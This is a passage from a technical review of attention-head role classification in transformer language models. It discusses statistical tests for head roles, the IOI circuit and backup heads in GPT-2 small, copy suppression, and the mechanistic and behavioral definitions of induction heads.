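The same 40% is too little for a head to count as local in a short input, but far more than enough in a long one. At either length, a head can qualify for the delimiter role more easily than for the local role, because the delimiter sieve is smaller. The score puts all roles on one scale, but a score of 3 is harder to reach for some roles than for others.

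The block role is an extreme case, because even a perfect block head fails the test if every token counts equally. Suppose each token attends only to its own sentence, and the two sentences have $a$ and $b$ tokens, with $n = a + b$. Tokens in the first sentence score $n/a$ and tokens in the second score $n/b$, so the average over all tokens is exactly 2, wherever the boundary falls. Pande and colleagues nevertheless report block heads in all three of their two-sentence tasks, so their calculation probably differed from the formula, perhaps by counting padding tokens in the input length.

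### The test and its threshold

The null hypothesis is that a head's mean score over all possible inputs is at most the threshold $\tau$. With $N$ inputs, a sample mean $\bar{\beta}$ and a sample standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar{\beta} - \tau}{s / \sqrt{N}}$$

The test is one-tailed because only a high score supports the role. The p-value is the probability of a $z$ at least this large when the true mean equals $\tau$. A head gets the role if the p-value is below 0.05, which happens when $z$ exceeds about 1.64.

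Pande and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 because the mean of all the scores in their data was about 2.8 and 3 is the next whole number. The threshold thus comes from the same data it is used to sort, and longer inputs or a different list of roles would have changed it. They explain the threshold as three times as much attention on tokens in the sieve as on tokens outside it, but the formula compares tokens in the sieve with all tokens. A local head that scores exactly 3 on 20 tokens gives each token in the sieve nine times as much attention as each token outside it.

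Outliers can still distort the test because it uses the mean. Suppose a head scores 15 on 200 inputs and 1 on the other 800. Its mean is 3.8, its standard deviation is 5.6, and $z$ is about 4.5, so it passes even though it has no preference for the sieve on 80% of inputs. A test of the median, or of the share of inputs on which the head scores above 3, would have revealed this.

### What bunched p-values can show

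Only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, and nearly all the rest were close to 0 or 1. Pande and colleagues took this as a sign that the test separates heads clearly, and gave it as a reason for setting the threshold at 3.

With 1,000 inputs per task, we would expect such bunching even if heads had no types at all. If a head's scores have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the mean is 0.063, and the p-value lies between 0.05 and 0.95 only when the sample mean is between about 2.90 and 3.10. If the average scores of all heads were spread evenly from 0 to 10, about 2% of them would fall in that range, close to the reported 1.8%. This even spread is hypothetical, but it shows that a continuous range of heads can produce the same bunching, and it would do so with a threshold of 2 or 4 as well.

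*Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on research with very large datasets, warns that p-values quickly approach zero as samples grow, even for effects of no practical significance. Pande and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing against a value of 3 rather than against no effect. By contrast, *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) tests whether a head in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, responds identically to pictures with and without animals. With enough pictures, even a tiny difference would be enough to reject that hypothesis.

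The scores are better evidence of separate types than the p-values, because they can show a gap between groups of heads. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a token has appeared before, comparing each head's attention to a repeated token's first occurrence with its attention to a random earlier position. Four heads had ratios between 51 and 146, and the next highest ratio was 2.7. Any threshold between 2.7 and 51 would have selected the same four heads.

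However, a head can show a clear gap and still be mislabeled. All four heads passed tests corrected for the number of heads, with p-values far below $10^{-20}$. Balogh then held the input length at 200 tokens and varied how many different tokens it contained. Head 3.0 responded to every new token as if it had appeared before, just as ordinary control heads did, so he relabeled it a general prefix-attention head. Its ratio of 51 remains valid, but the first test showed only that the head preferred repeated tokens, not that it could tell them from new ones.

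### Roles in four fine-tuned models

Pande and colleagues trained their own BERT-base and fine-tuned copies of it on four GLUE tasks: matching questions with answers (QNLI), recognizing duplicate questions (QQP), recognizing paraphrases (MRPC) and judging the sentiment of single sentences (SST-2). They ran 1,000 test inputs through each model.

On average, 73.43% of the heads were delimiter heads, about 106 of 144, and only 9.37% had no role. The first figure is partly due to the small delimiter sieve, since a modest share of attention is enough to pass. Overlaps with the delimiter role are also uninformative, because nearly three quarters of any other group of heads would be delimiter heads by chance alone.

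On average, 70.9% of syntactic heads were also local, though this ranged from 42.1% to 88.8% across tasks. The rank correlation between local and syntactic scores ranged from 0.73 for sentiment to 0.85 for paraphrases. Block heads overlapped little with local or syntactic heads.

The researchers also divided the four roles into nine narrower ones, for example by separating CLS from SEP and subjects from objects. One head in layer 7 of the QNLI model had eight of the nine. Heads with many roles were most common in layers 5 to 9, except in the duplicate-question model, where they were more common in the early layers.

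Fine-tuning changed the scores mainly in the last four layers. The average delimiter score fell in those layers, mostly because heads attended less to SEP, and the average block score rose. Pande and colleagues connected this to the idea that attention to SEP is a no-op. If so, some late heads were inactive less often after fine-tuning, though the averages do not show how many heads changed roles.

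### Two kinds of overlap

A head can pass two tests because both roles involve attending to the same tokens, or because it does two different things. The large overlap between local and syntactic heads seems to be mostly due to the first reason. Pande and colleagues also give this explanation, noting that many grammatically related words are close together. In their results, heads for subjects often also attend to the following tokens, and heads for objects to the preceding ones, as English word order would suggest.

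Suppose a head always gives all its attention to the next token, regardless of grammar. In the news text that Voita and colleagues used, 72% of adjectives came immediately before the noun they modified. In a 20-token input, the sieve for an adjective contains one noun, so the head scores 20 when that noun comes next and 0 otherwise. Its average is 14.4, almost five times the threshold. The sieve bias score has no position baseline like those in the older studies, so it cannot screen out such a head.

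Moving the related words apart is a better way to distinguish the two explanations. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did this with Pythia-14M, a very small GPT-style model. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the modifier that determines its meaning, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The modifier always came right before the noun, so a previous-token head would look like a disambiguation head. To check for this, they compared each head's attention to the modifier with its usual attention to the previous token, using one-tailed tests corrected for multiple comparisons.

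Both of their candidate heads, 2.0 and 2.1, passed this test at some point in training, but only 2.1 still passed at the end. (Their numbering starts from one, so they call these heads (3,1) and (3,2).) Then they inserted a phrase between the modifier and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 2.0 kept attending to the modifier, but 2.1 attended mainly to the word just before the noun. The head that still passed the test therefore depended on position.

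To establish the second kind of overlap, a study must show that a head contributes to the model's output in more than one way. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied translations in which the right word, such as a gendered pronoun, depends on an earlier sentence. They forced a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen link between tokens and counted the head as helpful if accuracy rose above the unmodified model's 99% confidence interval. Some heads helped with several links, across different languages and kinds of ambiguity. This is stronger evidence than an attention score, but a head may contribute more when forced than it normally does.

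Overlapping categories can also inflate these counts. In a separate test, where the model had to choose between two names, one head improved the result for five links. These links involve only three mentions of a name, because four of them form two pairs that each count the same mention twice, once at the position where the model predicts it and once at the next position, where the model receives it as input.

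Strong attention to a link did not mean that the model depended on it, as Kovaleva and colleagues had found in BERT. When Maka and colleagues varied one head's attention from a translated pronoun to the original pronoun between 1% and 99%, accuracy stayed within the confidence interval throughout.

### Heads that many tasks share

Researchers can also study the overlap between roles by checking which tasks depend on each head. He and Choi (2021), in *The Stem Cell Hypothesis*, fine-tuned BERT-base separately for five tasks: tagging parts of speech, finding names, two kinds of grammatical parsing, and labeling semantic roles. During training, a penalty pushed each model to switch off heads. About half the heads were enough for each task, with little or no loss of performance, and the models mostly kept the same ones. The correlation in head use between any two tasks ranged from 0.73 to 0.91.

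When He and Choi trained one model on all five tasks, it scored 0.07 to 0.63 points lower on each task than the separate models. They proposed that some heads are like stem cells, in that many tasks use them and each can become a specialist, but training cannot adapt them to very different tasks at once. Removing about half of the jointly trained model's heads had little effect, so the tasks seemed to compete for the same heads while hardly using others.

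This is good evidence that tasks share heads, but weaker evidence that the shared heads have several roles. A head that only attends to the previous token has one role, and all five tasks might need it. The drop in joint training could also come from competition in the feed-forward networks, which the tasks also shared. He and Choi also argue that some heads must have several roles because they tested heads on 203 linguistic labels, more than BERT's 144 heads. But they picked the best head for each label, and with more labels than heads, at least one head must be chosen twice, even if it is not very good at either label.

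Later studies, which used larger models and different measures, found more separation. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) scored heads on eight functions and found generally low correlations between the functions. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored every head of several language models on eight functions, including retrieving information from the text and recalling stored knowledge. They trained a classifier to predict from the heads' outputs which function a question required, and measured how much each head contributed to the prediction.

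Ma and colleagues present this as a method for many-to-many links between heads and functions, but each question has only one label, and they acknowledge as a limitation that they assume one function per head. Their ablations suggest that this assumption is too simple. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads left 33% of the answers to recall questions largely unchanged, while suppressing the recall heads left 38% largely unchanged. By this measure, the retrieval heads mattered at least as much for recall as the recall heads did. By a second measure, similarity to the original answers, the recall heads mattered more for recall, and suppressing them did little damage to retrieval.

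*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares selected heads with random ones, both on the task in question and on another task. The study chose five heads that seemed important for copying. Ablating them raised the model's prediction loss on new copying examples by 0.412 nats, against an average of 0.029 for matched random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws did as much damage. To check whether the heads were specific to copying, the study subtracted the damage on an arithmetic task from the damage on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, which is within the range that random heads produced (their 95th percentile was 0.163). The five heads clearly contribute to the model's performance, but the evidence that copying is their particular role is only suggestive.

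## Roles found by tracing single tasks in GPT-style models

Most studies of BERT began with a role, such as linking objects to verbs, and looked for heads that fit it. Wang and colleagues instead picked one task that GPT-2 small does well, found the heads that affect the model's answer, and then worked out what each contributes. Their names for heads, such as "name mover" and "S-inhibition head", describe steps in a computation. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on more efficient attention for long texts, still calls the result "the canonical worked example" of head-level circuit discovery.

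### The task and the tracing method

The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues made such prompts from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in this example. Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the indirect object had a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time.

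Ordinary activation patching lets a change in one head spread through every later head, so it doesn't show which of them the first head acts on. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which tests one route at a time. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". They then passed one head's output from the second run directly to a chosen receiver in the first run, such as the final logits or the queries of a later head. They held the other heads fixed so that the change could not travel through them. If the logit difference drops sharply, the route carries information that the model needs for the task.

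The researchers worked backward from the logits. They first found the heads that act directly on the answer, then looked for the heads that act on those, and so on.

### One prompt through 26 heads

The table lists the heads in roughly the order in which the model computes them, with the words of the example prompt.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
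| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Marks "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
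| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last "to" | Names, varying by head | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, "John". These heads affect the answer indirectly by changing the queries of the name movers, which would otherwise attend to both names.

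The evidence is best for the name movers. On average they gave 59% of their attention to the indirect object, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also tested the OV circuits without relying on the heads' attention patterns. They multiplied the vector at each name after the first layer by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding, then checked whether the same name was among the top five logits. The name movers passed this test for more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98% on the same test with the sign reversed.

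For the S-inhibition heads, the researchers patched all four at once, and the name movers shifted attention back to the first "John". They then asked what the four heads write. One possibility was the name to avoid, and another was its position. They built prompts that kept one of these signals and reversed or scrambled the other, and found that a simple sum fits the results:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

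Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal, so the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a position in the sentence.

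The evidence for the early heads is more uneven. Wang and colleagues ran the model on random tokens followed by an exact repeat, which removes grammar and meaning. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 ranked in the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token, and 5.5 and 6.9 ranked in the top five for the induction pattern. The other three members are "fuzzy" versions, which the researchers added because path patching showed that they affect the S-inhibition heads. Head 0.10 did not stand out in the random-token test, and 5.8 gives less than 10% of its attention to "went".

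Wang and colleagues say they did not have time to fully check the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads. They also note that the induction heads have an unexpected role in IOI. Under both the behavioral and the mechanistic definition, an induction head helps predict the token it attends to. In IOI, that token ("went") is not the answer, and the model instead uses the heads' output as a pointer.

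### How complete the circuit is

Wang and colleagues tested the 26 heads as a group. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model and $C$ the circuit. To get $C$, they replaced the output of every head outside the group with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. They kept each of the 26 heads only at the positions where the circuit uses it, or 1.1% of all pairs of head and position.

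The first criterion, faithfulness, requires a small gap between the model's score and the circuit's, $|F(M) - F(C)|$. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit reached 87% of the model's score. However, a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative, backup and fuzzy heads, had a gap of only 0.1. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be better, even though it leaves out two of the seven classes.

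Completeness is a harder test. The researchers removed a set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, and compared what was left:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the circuit contains everything relevant, this gap should be small for every $K$. It was small for random sets and for whole classes. But when the researchers searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full score of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them. The search found similarly large gaps for the 13-head circuit, so the additional heads did little to reduce the largest gaps.

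The last criterion, minimality, requires every head to make a difference after some other set of heads has been removed. All 26 passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference, and a change in either direction counted. The third name mover, 9.6, therefore counted as necessary even though removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 improved the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

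The circuit also leaves the feed-forward networks in place without explaining them. Knocking out all but the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads cannot do the task alone.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers after knocking out all three name movers at once. They expected the logit difference to collapse, but it fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those heads still knocked out, they found other heads copying the name to the output.

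The paper puts eight of these heads in a new class, using a rule it calls arbitrary. A head had to have an effect above 2% and not already belong to another class. Some S-inhibition heads also helped raise the logit difference after the knockout but kept their old label. Head 10.7 also kept its label, although it had switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. This rule is part of the reason the seven classes don't overlap.

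In the undamaged model, the eight heads have little in common. Four behave like weak name movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it, while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The class groups heads by how they respond to an intervention, and researchers who only observed the model would have had no reason to put them together.

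Backup heads make it hard to say what a head is for. Removing head 9.9 from the intact model has a different effect from removing it from a model without backup heads. Kadem and Zheng argue more generally that a component's importance is not a property of that component alone if the effect of removing it depends on whether another is present. A claim about a head's role should therefore specify the state of the other heads, but few labels include this information.

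McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained part of the effect in the same model. After removing the name movers, they measured every later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the removal ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The share of the self-repair due to head $c$ is then

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

A head can account for much of the repair without ever favoring the right answer. If its contribution rises from −2 before the removal to −0.5 afterward, it adds 1.5 to the repair while still counting against the right answer. The negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the repair, mainly in this way. They suppress names that the name movers predict, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed.

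Backup heads respond in the opposite direction, attending less to "Mary" while the name movers are copying it. When the copying stops, they attend to "Mary" more and copy it themselves. McDougall and colleagues could not establish what triggers the change. When they removed the component for "Mary" from the name movers' output, most backup heads hardly reacted, so these heads must respond to something else in that output.

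Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors networks that still work without them. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, a family of GPT-style models trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the part of self-repair that comes from negative heads, though it may still explain the backup heads.

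### Head 10.7 under three names

Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 a negative name mover because it lowers the logit of the correct name. They guessed that it hedges the model's predictions, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong. McDougall and colleagues then examined the head on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages, and proposed a more general description, copy suppression.

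In the prompt "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love", which has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. In the IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appeared earlier, so the head lowers the logit for "Mary" even though it is the correct answer.

To see how common this is, the researchers sampled from the 5% of positions where the head affected the output most. In 80% of the samples, an earlier prediction matched a word already in the text, the head attended to that word, and the word was among the ten tokens it suppressed most. The head's weights are consistent with this description. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten the head suppresses most when it attends to that token. For 95.7%, the head gives the token its highest attention score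 when the query contains a prediction of that token.

They then estimated how much of the head's effect copy suppression covers. They deleted everything the head does except two things. It could write only to lower the logit of the token it attended to, and it could do so only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They compared the result with mean ablation of the head:

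$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

Each $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from their normal values. By this measure, the reduced head explained 76.9% of the effect. The figure was 82% when measured by the average change in the model's loss, but 45% when measured by the average absolute change, which counts improvements and damage alike. Head 10.7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, and these opposite changes cancel out in the average used for the 82% figure.

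Two further results make 76.9% look high. The same deletions preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so the test is rather permissive. A stricter version of the test calculated the head's attention only from the tokens the model was predicting. It recovered 25% of the effect, and 61% after the researchers allowed for related words and fitted a correction for each token. From this, they conclude that the head has other important functions. Copy suppression is well supported as its main role, but the share it explains depends heavily on the measure.

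The new name also covers what researchers had called "anti-induction" heads, which lower the probability that a repeated sequence will continue as it did before. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranked first both for this behavior on random tokens and for suppression in IOI. Here three names describe one mechanism on three kinds of input, so a head with several labels isn't necessarily polysemantic.

It remains unclear why such heads form. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which would fit the idea that it is a "calibration head". They warn that the head could be affecting confidence only as a side effect of suppressing careless copying.

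### Heads with more than one name

At least four heads of GPT-2 small have two or more published names.

| Head | Name | Study | Task or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | Wang and colleagues | IOI |
| 10.7 | Copy suppression head | McDougall and colleagues | Web text |
| 10.7 | Anti-induction head | McDougall and colleagues | Repeated random tokens |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | Wang and colleagues | IOI |
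| 11.10 | Copy suppression head | McDougall and colleagues | Web text and IOI |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition head | Wang and colleagues | IOI |
| 8.10 | Negative head | McDougall and colleagues | Confidence of predictions |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token head | Wang and colleagues | IOI and repeated random tokens |
| 3.0 | General prefix-attention head | Balogh | Inputs with few or many different tokens |

These heads have two names for different reasons. For 10.7 and 11.10, a broad description replaced a narrow one. Head 8.10 may have two roles, steering the attention of later heads and directly lowering the model's confidence, but the only evidence for the second is a measurement of the head's direct contribution. The names for 3.0 conflict. Wang and colleagues measured its attention to earlier copies of repeated tokens. Balogh relabeled it because of its response to new tokens, which Wang and colleagues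 had not measured.

### New tasks bring new classes

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads. They studied multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. To answer, the model has to identify the correct option and then give its letter, and they traced only the second step. When answering by letter, the model scored 68%, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, which is close to chance.

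Thirty-two heads and 13 feed-forward networks accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. The researchers sorted the heads into four groups by their attention, weighted by the size of the value vectors:

- Correct letter heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit.
- Uniform heads spread their attention over all the letters.
- Single letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
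- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen information that is already there.

Earlier in the model, Lieberum and colleagues found content gatherers, which attend to the text of the right answer and provide information that determines where the correct letter heads attend. They describe the boundaries between the four groups as "not sharp". Their account of amplification heads is a hypothesis based on the heads' attention patterns and late position in the model.

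They tested the correct letter heads more thoroughly. On the original questions, they could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance, and these dimensions seemed to encode "nth item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the reduced attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When they used the numbers 1 to 4, the heads did not seem to contribute at all. The name "correct letter head" is accurate for the usual format, but the broader reading, that these heads track position in a list, holds only in part.

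Factual recall produced another set of classes. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, gave Pythia-2.8b prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could split its effect on the correct answer into a part from the subject ("The Colosseum") and a part from the relation ("is in the country of"). With $D_S$ and $D_R$ for the average of each part over prompts with the same relation, the classes are:

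$$\frac{D_S}{D_R} > 10:\ \text{subject head}, \qquad \frac{D_R}{D_S} > 10:\ \text{relation head}, \qquad \text{otherwise: mixed head}$$

A subject head retrieves facts about the subject of a prompt, even facts the prompt doesn't call for. For example, one such head still raises the logit of "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. A relation head raises the logits of many countries on that prompt, whatever the subject is. The correct answer gets the highest logit because both kinds of head raise it, while only one kind raises each wrong answer.

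The "mixed" label covers a wide range of ratios. A head with a ratio of 11 is a subject head and one with a ratio of 9 is mixed, although they behave almost identically. The mixed class also includes heads with a ratio of 1/9, which are nearly relation heads. Reporting the ratio itself would avoid this problem. A head's label also depends on the relation, so the same head could be a subject head for sports and a mixed head for countries. Finally, the model moves some information about the subject into the relation tokens before these heads act, so the source token does not always show where a fact came from.

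Chughtai and colleagues used their result to criticize the IOI study. To answer "Mary", a model has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. The logit difference compares two names, so it cancels out any effect that makes names more likely in general. A head that raised the logits of all names equally, as relation heads do for countries, would not be assigned a class in the IOI circuit, however much it helped the model answer.

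Heads are less central in the greater-than task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 makes sense. They found that the last feed-forward networks raise the probability of later years. Heads have to bring the start year to the final position, but a list of head types would leave out the comparison.

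### How far tasks share the same heads

If every task needed its own classes of heads, the list of head types would grow with each new task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether this is the case by comparing IOI with a task called Colored Objects. Each Colored Objects prompt gives one solved example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. GPT-2 small did badly at this task, so the researchers traced both tasks in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads.

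Each stage of the tracing kept the top 2% of heads. The two circuits had 32 heads between them and shared 25 (78%), including most of the mover, duplicate token and induction heads. IOI also used three inhibition heads and a negative mover, while Colored Objects used three content gatherers, a name borrowed from the Chinchilla study.

The 78% overlap is large but imprecise. Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap, and they chose the 2% threshold because it was just enough to include the known parts of both circuits. They also picked Colored Objects because it seemed to need a strategy similar to IOI's. Circuits for less similar tasks overlapped much less. Of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit of GPT-2 medium, 3 also belonged to the IOI circuit and 4 to the Colored Objects circuit. The circuit for a task about capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components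 with both, all of them mover heads. Copying a word to the output seems to be a general role, while the steps that choose the word differ more from task to task.

Merullo and colleagues also used the IOI circuit to predict how to make GPT-2 medium more accurate. The model always answered with one of the three colors but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, and the inhibition heads spread their signal over all the colors. When they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%.

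This does not show that the model could solve the task better by itself, because the intervention supplied the information about which answers were wrong. The useful evidence comes from the mover heads, which the researchers did not change. Their attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, as the IOI account predicts. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore also holds outside sentences about people and gifts.

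Class names transfer less neatly between models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, which hurts performance on IOI. In GPT-2 medium, the negative mover is head 19.1, which was the most important head for the logit difference. It attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit instead, which helps performance. The class name fits in both models because these heads lower the logit of whatever they attend to, but they have opposite effects on the task.

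In larger models, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on Colored Objects, but they were not among the most important for that task. This suggests that a role can carry over between tasks even when different heads perform it best.

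### The IOI circuit on other prompts

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the prompt introduces both people and before John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

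The prediction was right, but on the misleading prompts the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the account of the circuit does not cover. Their name describes what they do when only the subject repeats. They might inhibit any repeated name, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

In a more recent paper, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of IOI prompts right, compared with the earlier 99.3%, on prompts with varied names, places, objects and sentence templates. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John", even if a third word was more likely than both. The newer figure doesn't directly measure what the heads do, but it does mean that a circuit based on average scores may describe the successful prompts better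 than the failures.

The IOI circuit's fame also makes it harder to confirm with automated tools. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5 describing the circuit, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads. GPT-5 gives 5.8 and 6.9 as the standard induction heads, although the best-supported pair is 5.5 and 6.9, and it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. A language model that assigns these roles to heads in GPT-2 small may be drawing on published descriptions, so its agreement with Wang and colleagues is not an independent replication.

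## Behavioral and mechanistic definitions of induction heads

The IOI circuit contains four "induction heads", although the model uses their output as a pointer rather than as a prediction. Whether the name fits depends on the definition. Elhage and colleagues introduced induction heads in 2021, defining them by a mechanism they had worked out in small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, redefined them by behavior and applied the name to any head that continues repeated random sequences in a certain way. The two definitions agree well in very small models, but nobody has shown that they pick out the same heads in large ones.

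### How two heads continue a repeated phrase

Suppose a model reads "Ada Price met Ada". An induction head raises the probability of "Price", the word that followed "Ada" the first time. The head needs an earlier attention layer to do this, because each attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and the original vector for "Price" contains nothing about the word before it. Olsson and colleagues note that models with a single layer therefore have no induction heads.

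In the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found, a head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. This previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes a copy of that token into a separate part of the residual stream. The vector at "Price" then contains both "Price" and a record that "Ada" came before. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its keys from these records. At the second "Ada" its query represents "Ada", which matches the key at "Price". With an invented score of 4 for a match and 0 otherwise, the second "Ada" attends as follows:

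| Token | Recorded predecessor | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 | 0.02 |
| Ada | Start | 0 | 0.02 |
| Price | Ada | 4 | 0.93 |
| met | Price | 0 | 0.02 |
| Ada | met | 0 | 0.02 |

The head's OV circuit then copies the token at the attended position, which raises the logit of "Price". "Price" determines what the head writes but does not influence where it attends.

The weights show the same thing. Let $x_j$ be the vector at position $j$ before the previous-token head acts, and let $P$ be that head's OV matrix. After it has acted, the vector at $j$ is about $x_j + x_{j-1}P$. If we ignore what it writes at position $i$, the induction head's score for attending from $i$ to $j$ is

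$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\left(x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} + x_i W_{QK} P^{\top} x_{j-1}^{\top}\right)$$

The first term depends on the attended token and the second on its predecessor. In an induction head the second term dominates, and it is large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this dependence of the later head's keys on the earlier head's output K-composition. They applied their eigenvalue test for copying to the OV circuits, and a similar test for matching to the second term. All the induction heads in their two-layer model scored near the maximum on both tests. The matching test was not fully independent, because they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition, but heads can have strong K-composition without matching tokens.

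The mechanism is only the simplest way to build such a head. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test on two-layer models without feed-forward networks, which are about the simplest models that can contain an induction head. He and his colleagues replaced a head's attention with an idealized version and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to the start token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens, so that "A B C … A B" leads to C, recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

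Olsson and colleagues also report signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. The earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token instead of the previous token. In the example, it attends to the first "Ada" at position 1 and copies that position into the vector at the second "Ada". The induction head shifts the position forward by one in its query and attends to position 2, which is "Price". Its attention pattern is the same as before, although the model computes it differently and with another type of earlier head.

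### Two scores on random tokens

Reading a mechanism from weights is much harder in models with feed-forward networks, so Olsson and colleagues chose a definition that uses only the model's activations. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that would come next if the sequence repeats (prefix matching), and its output must raise the attended token's logit (copying). Random tokens rule out heads that merely attend to plausible next words, because no random token is a more plausible continuation than another.

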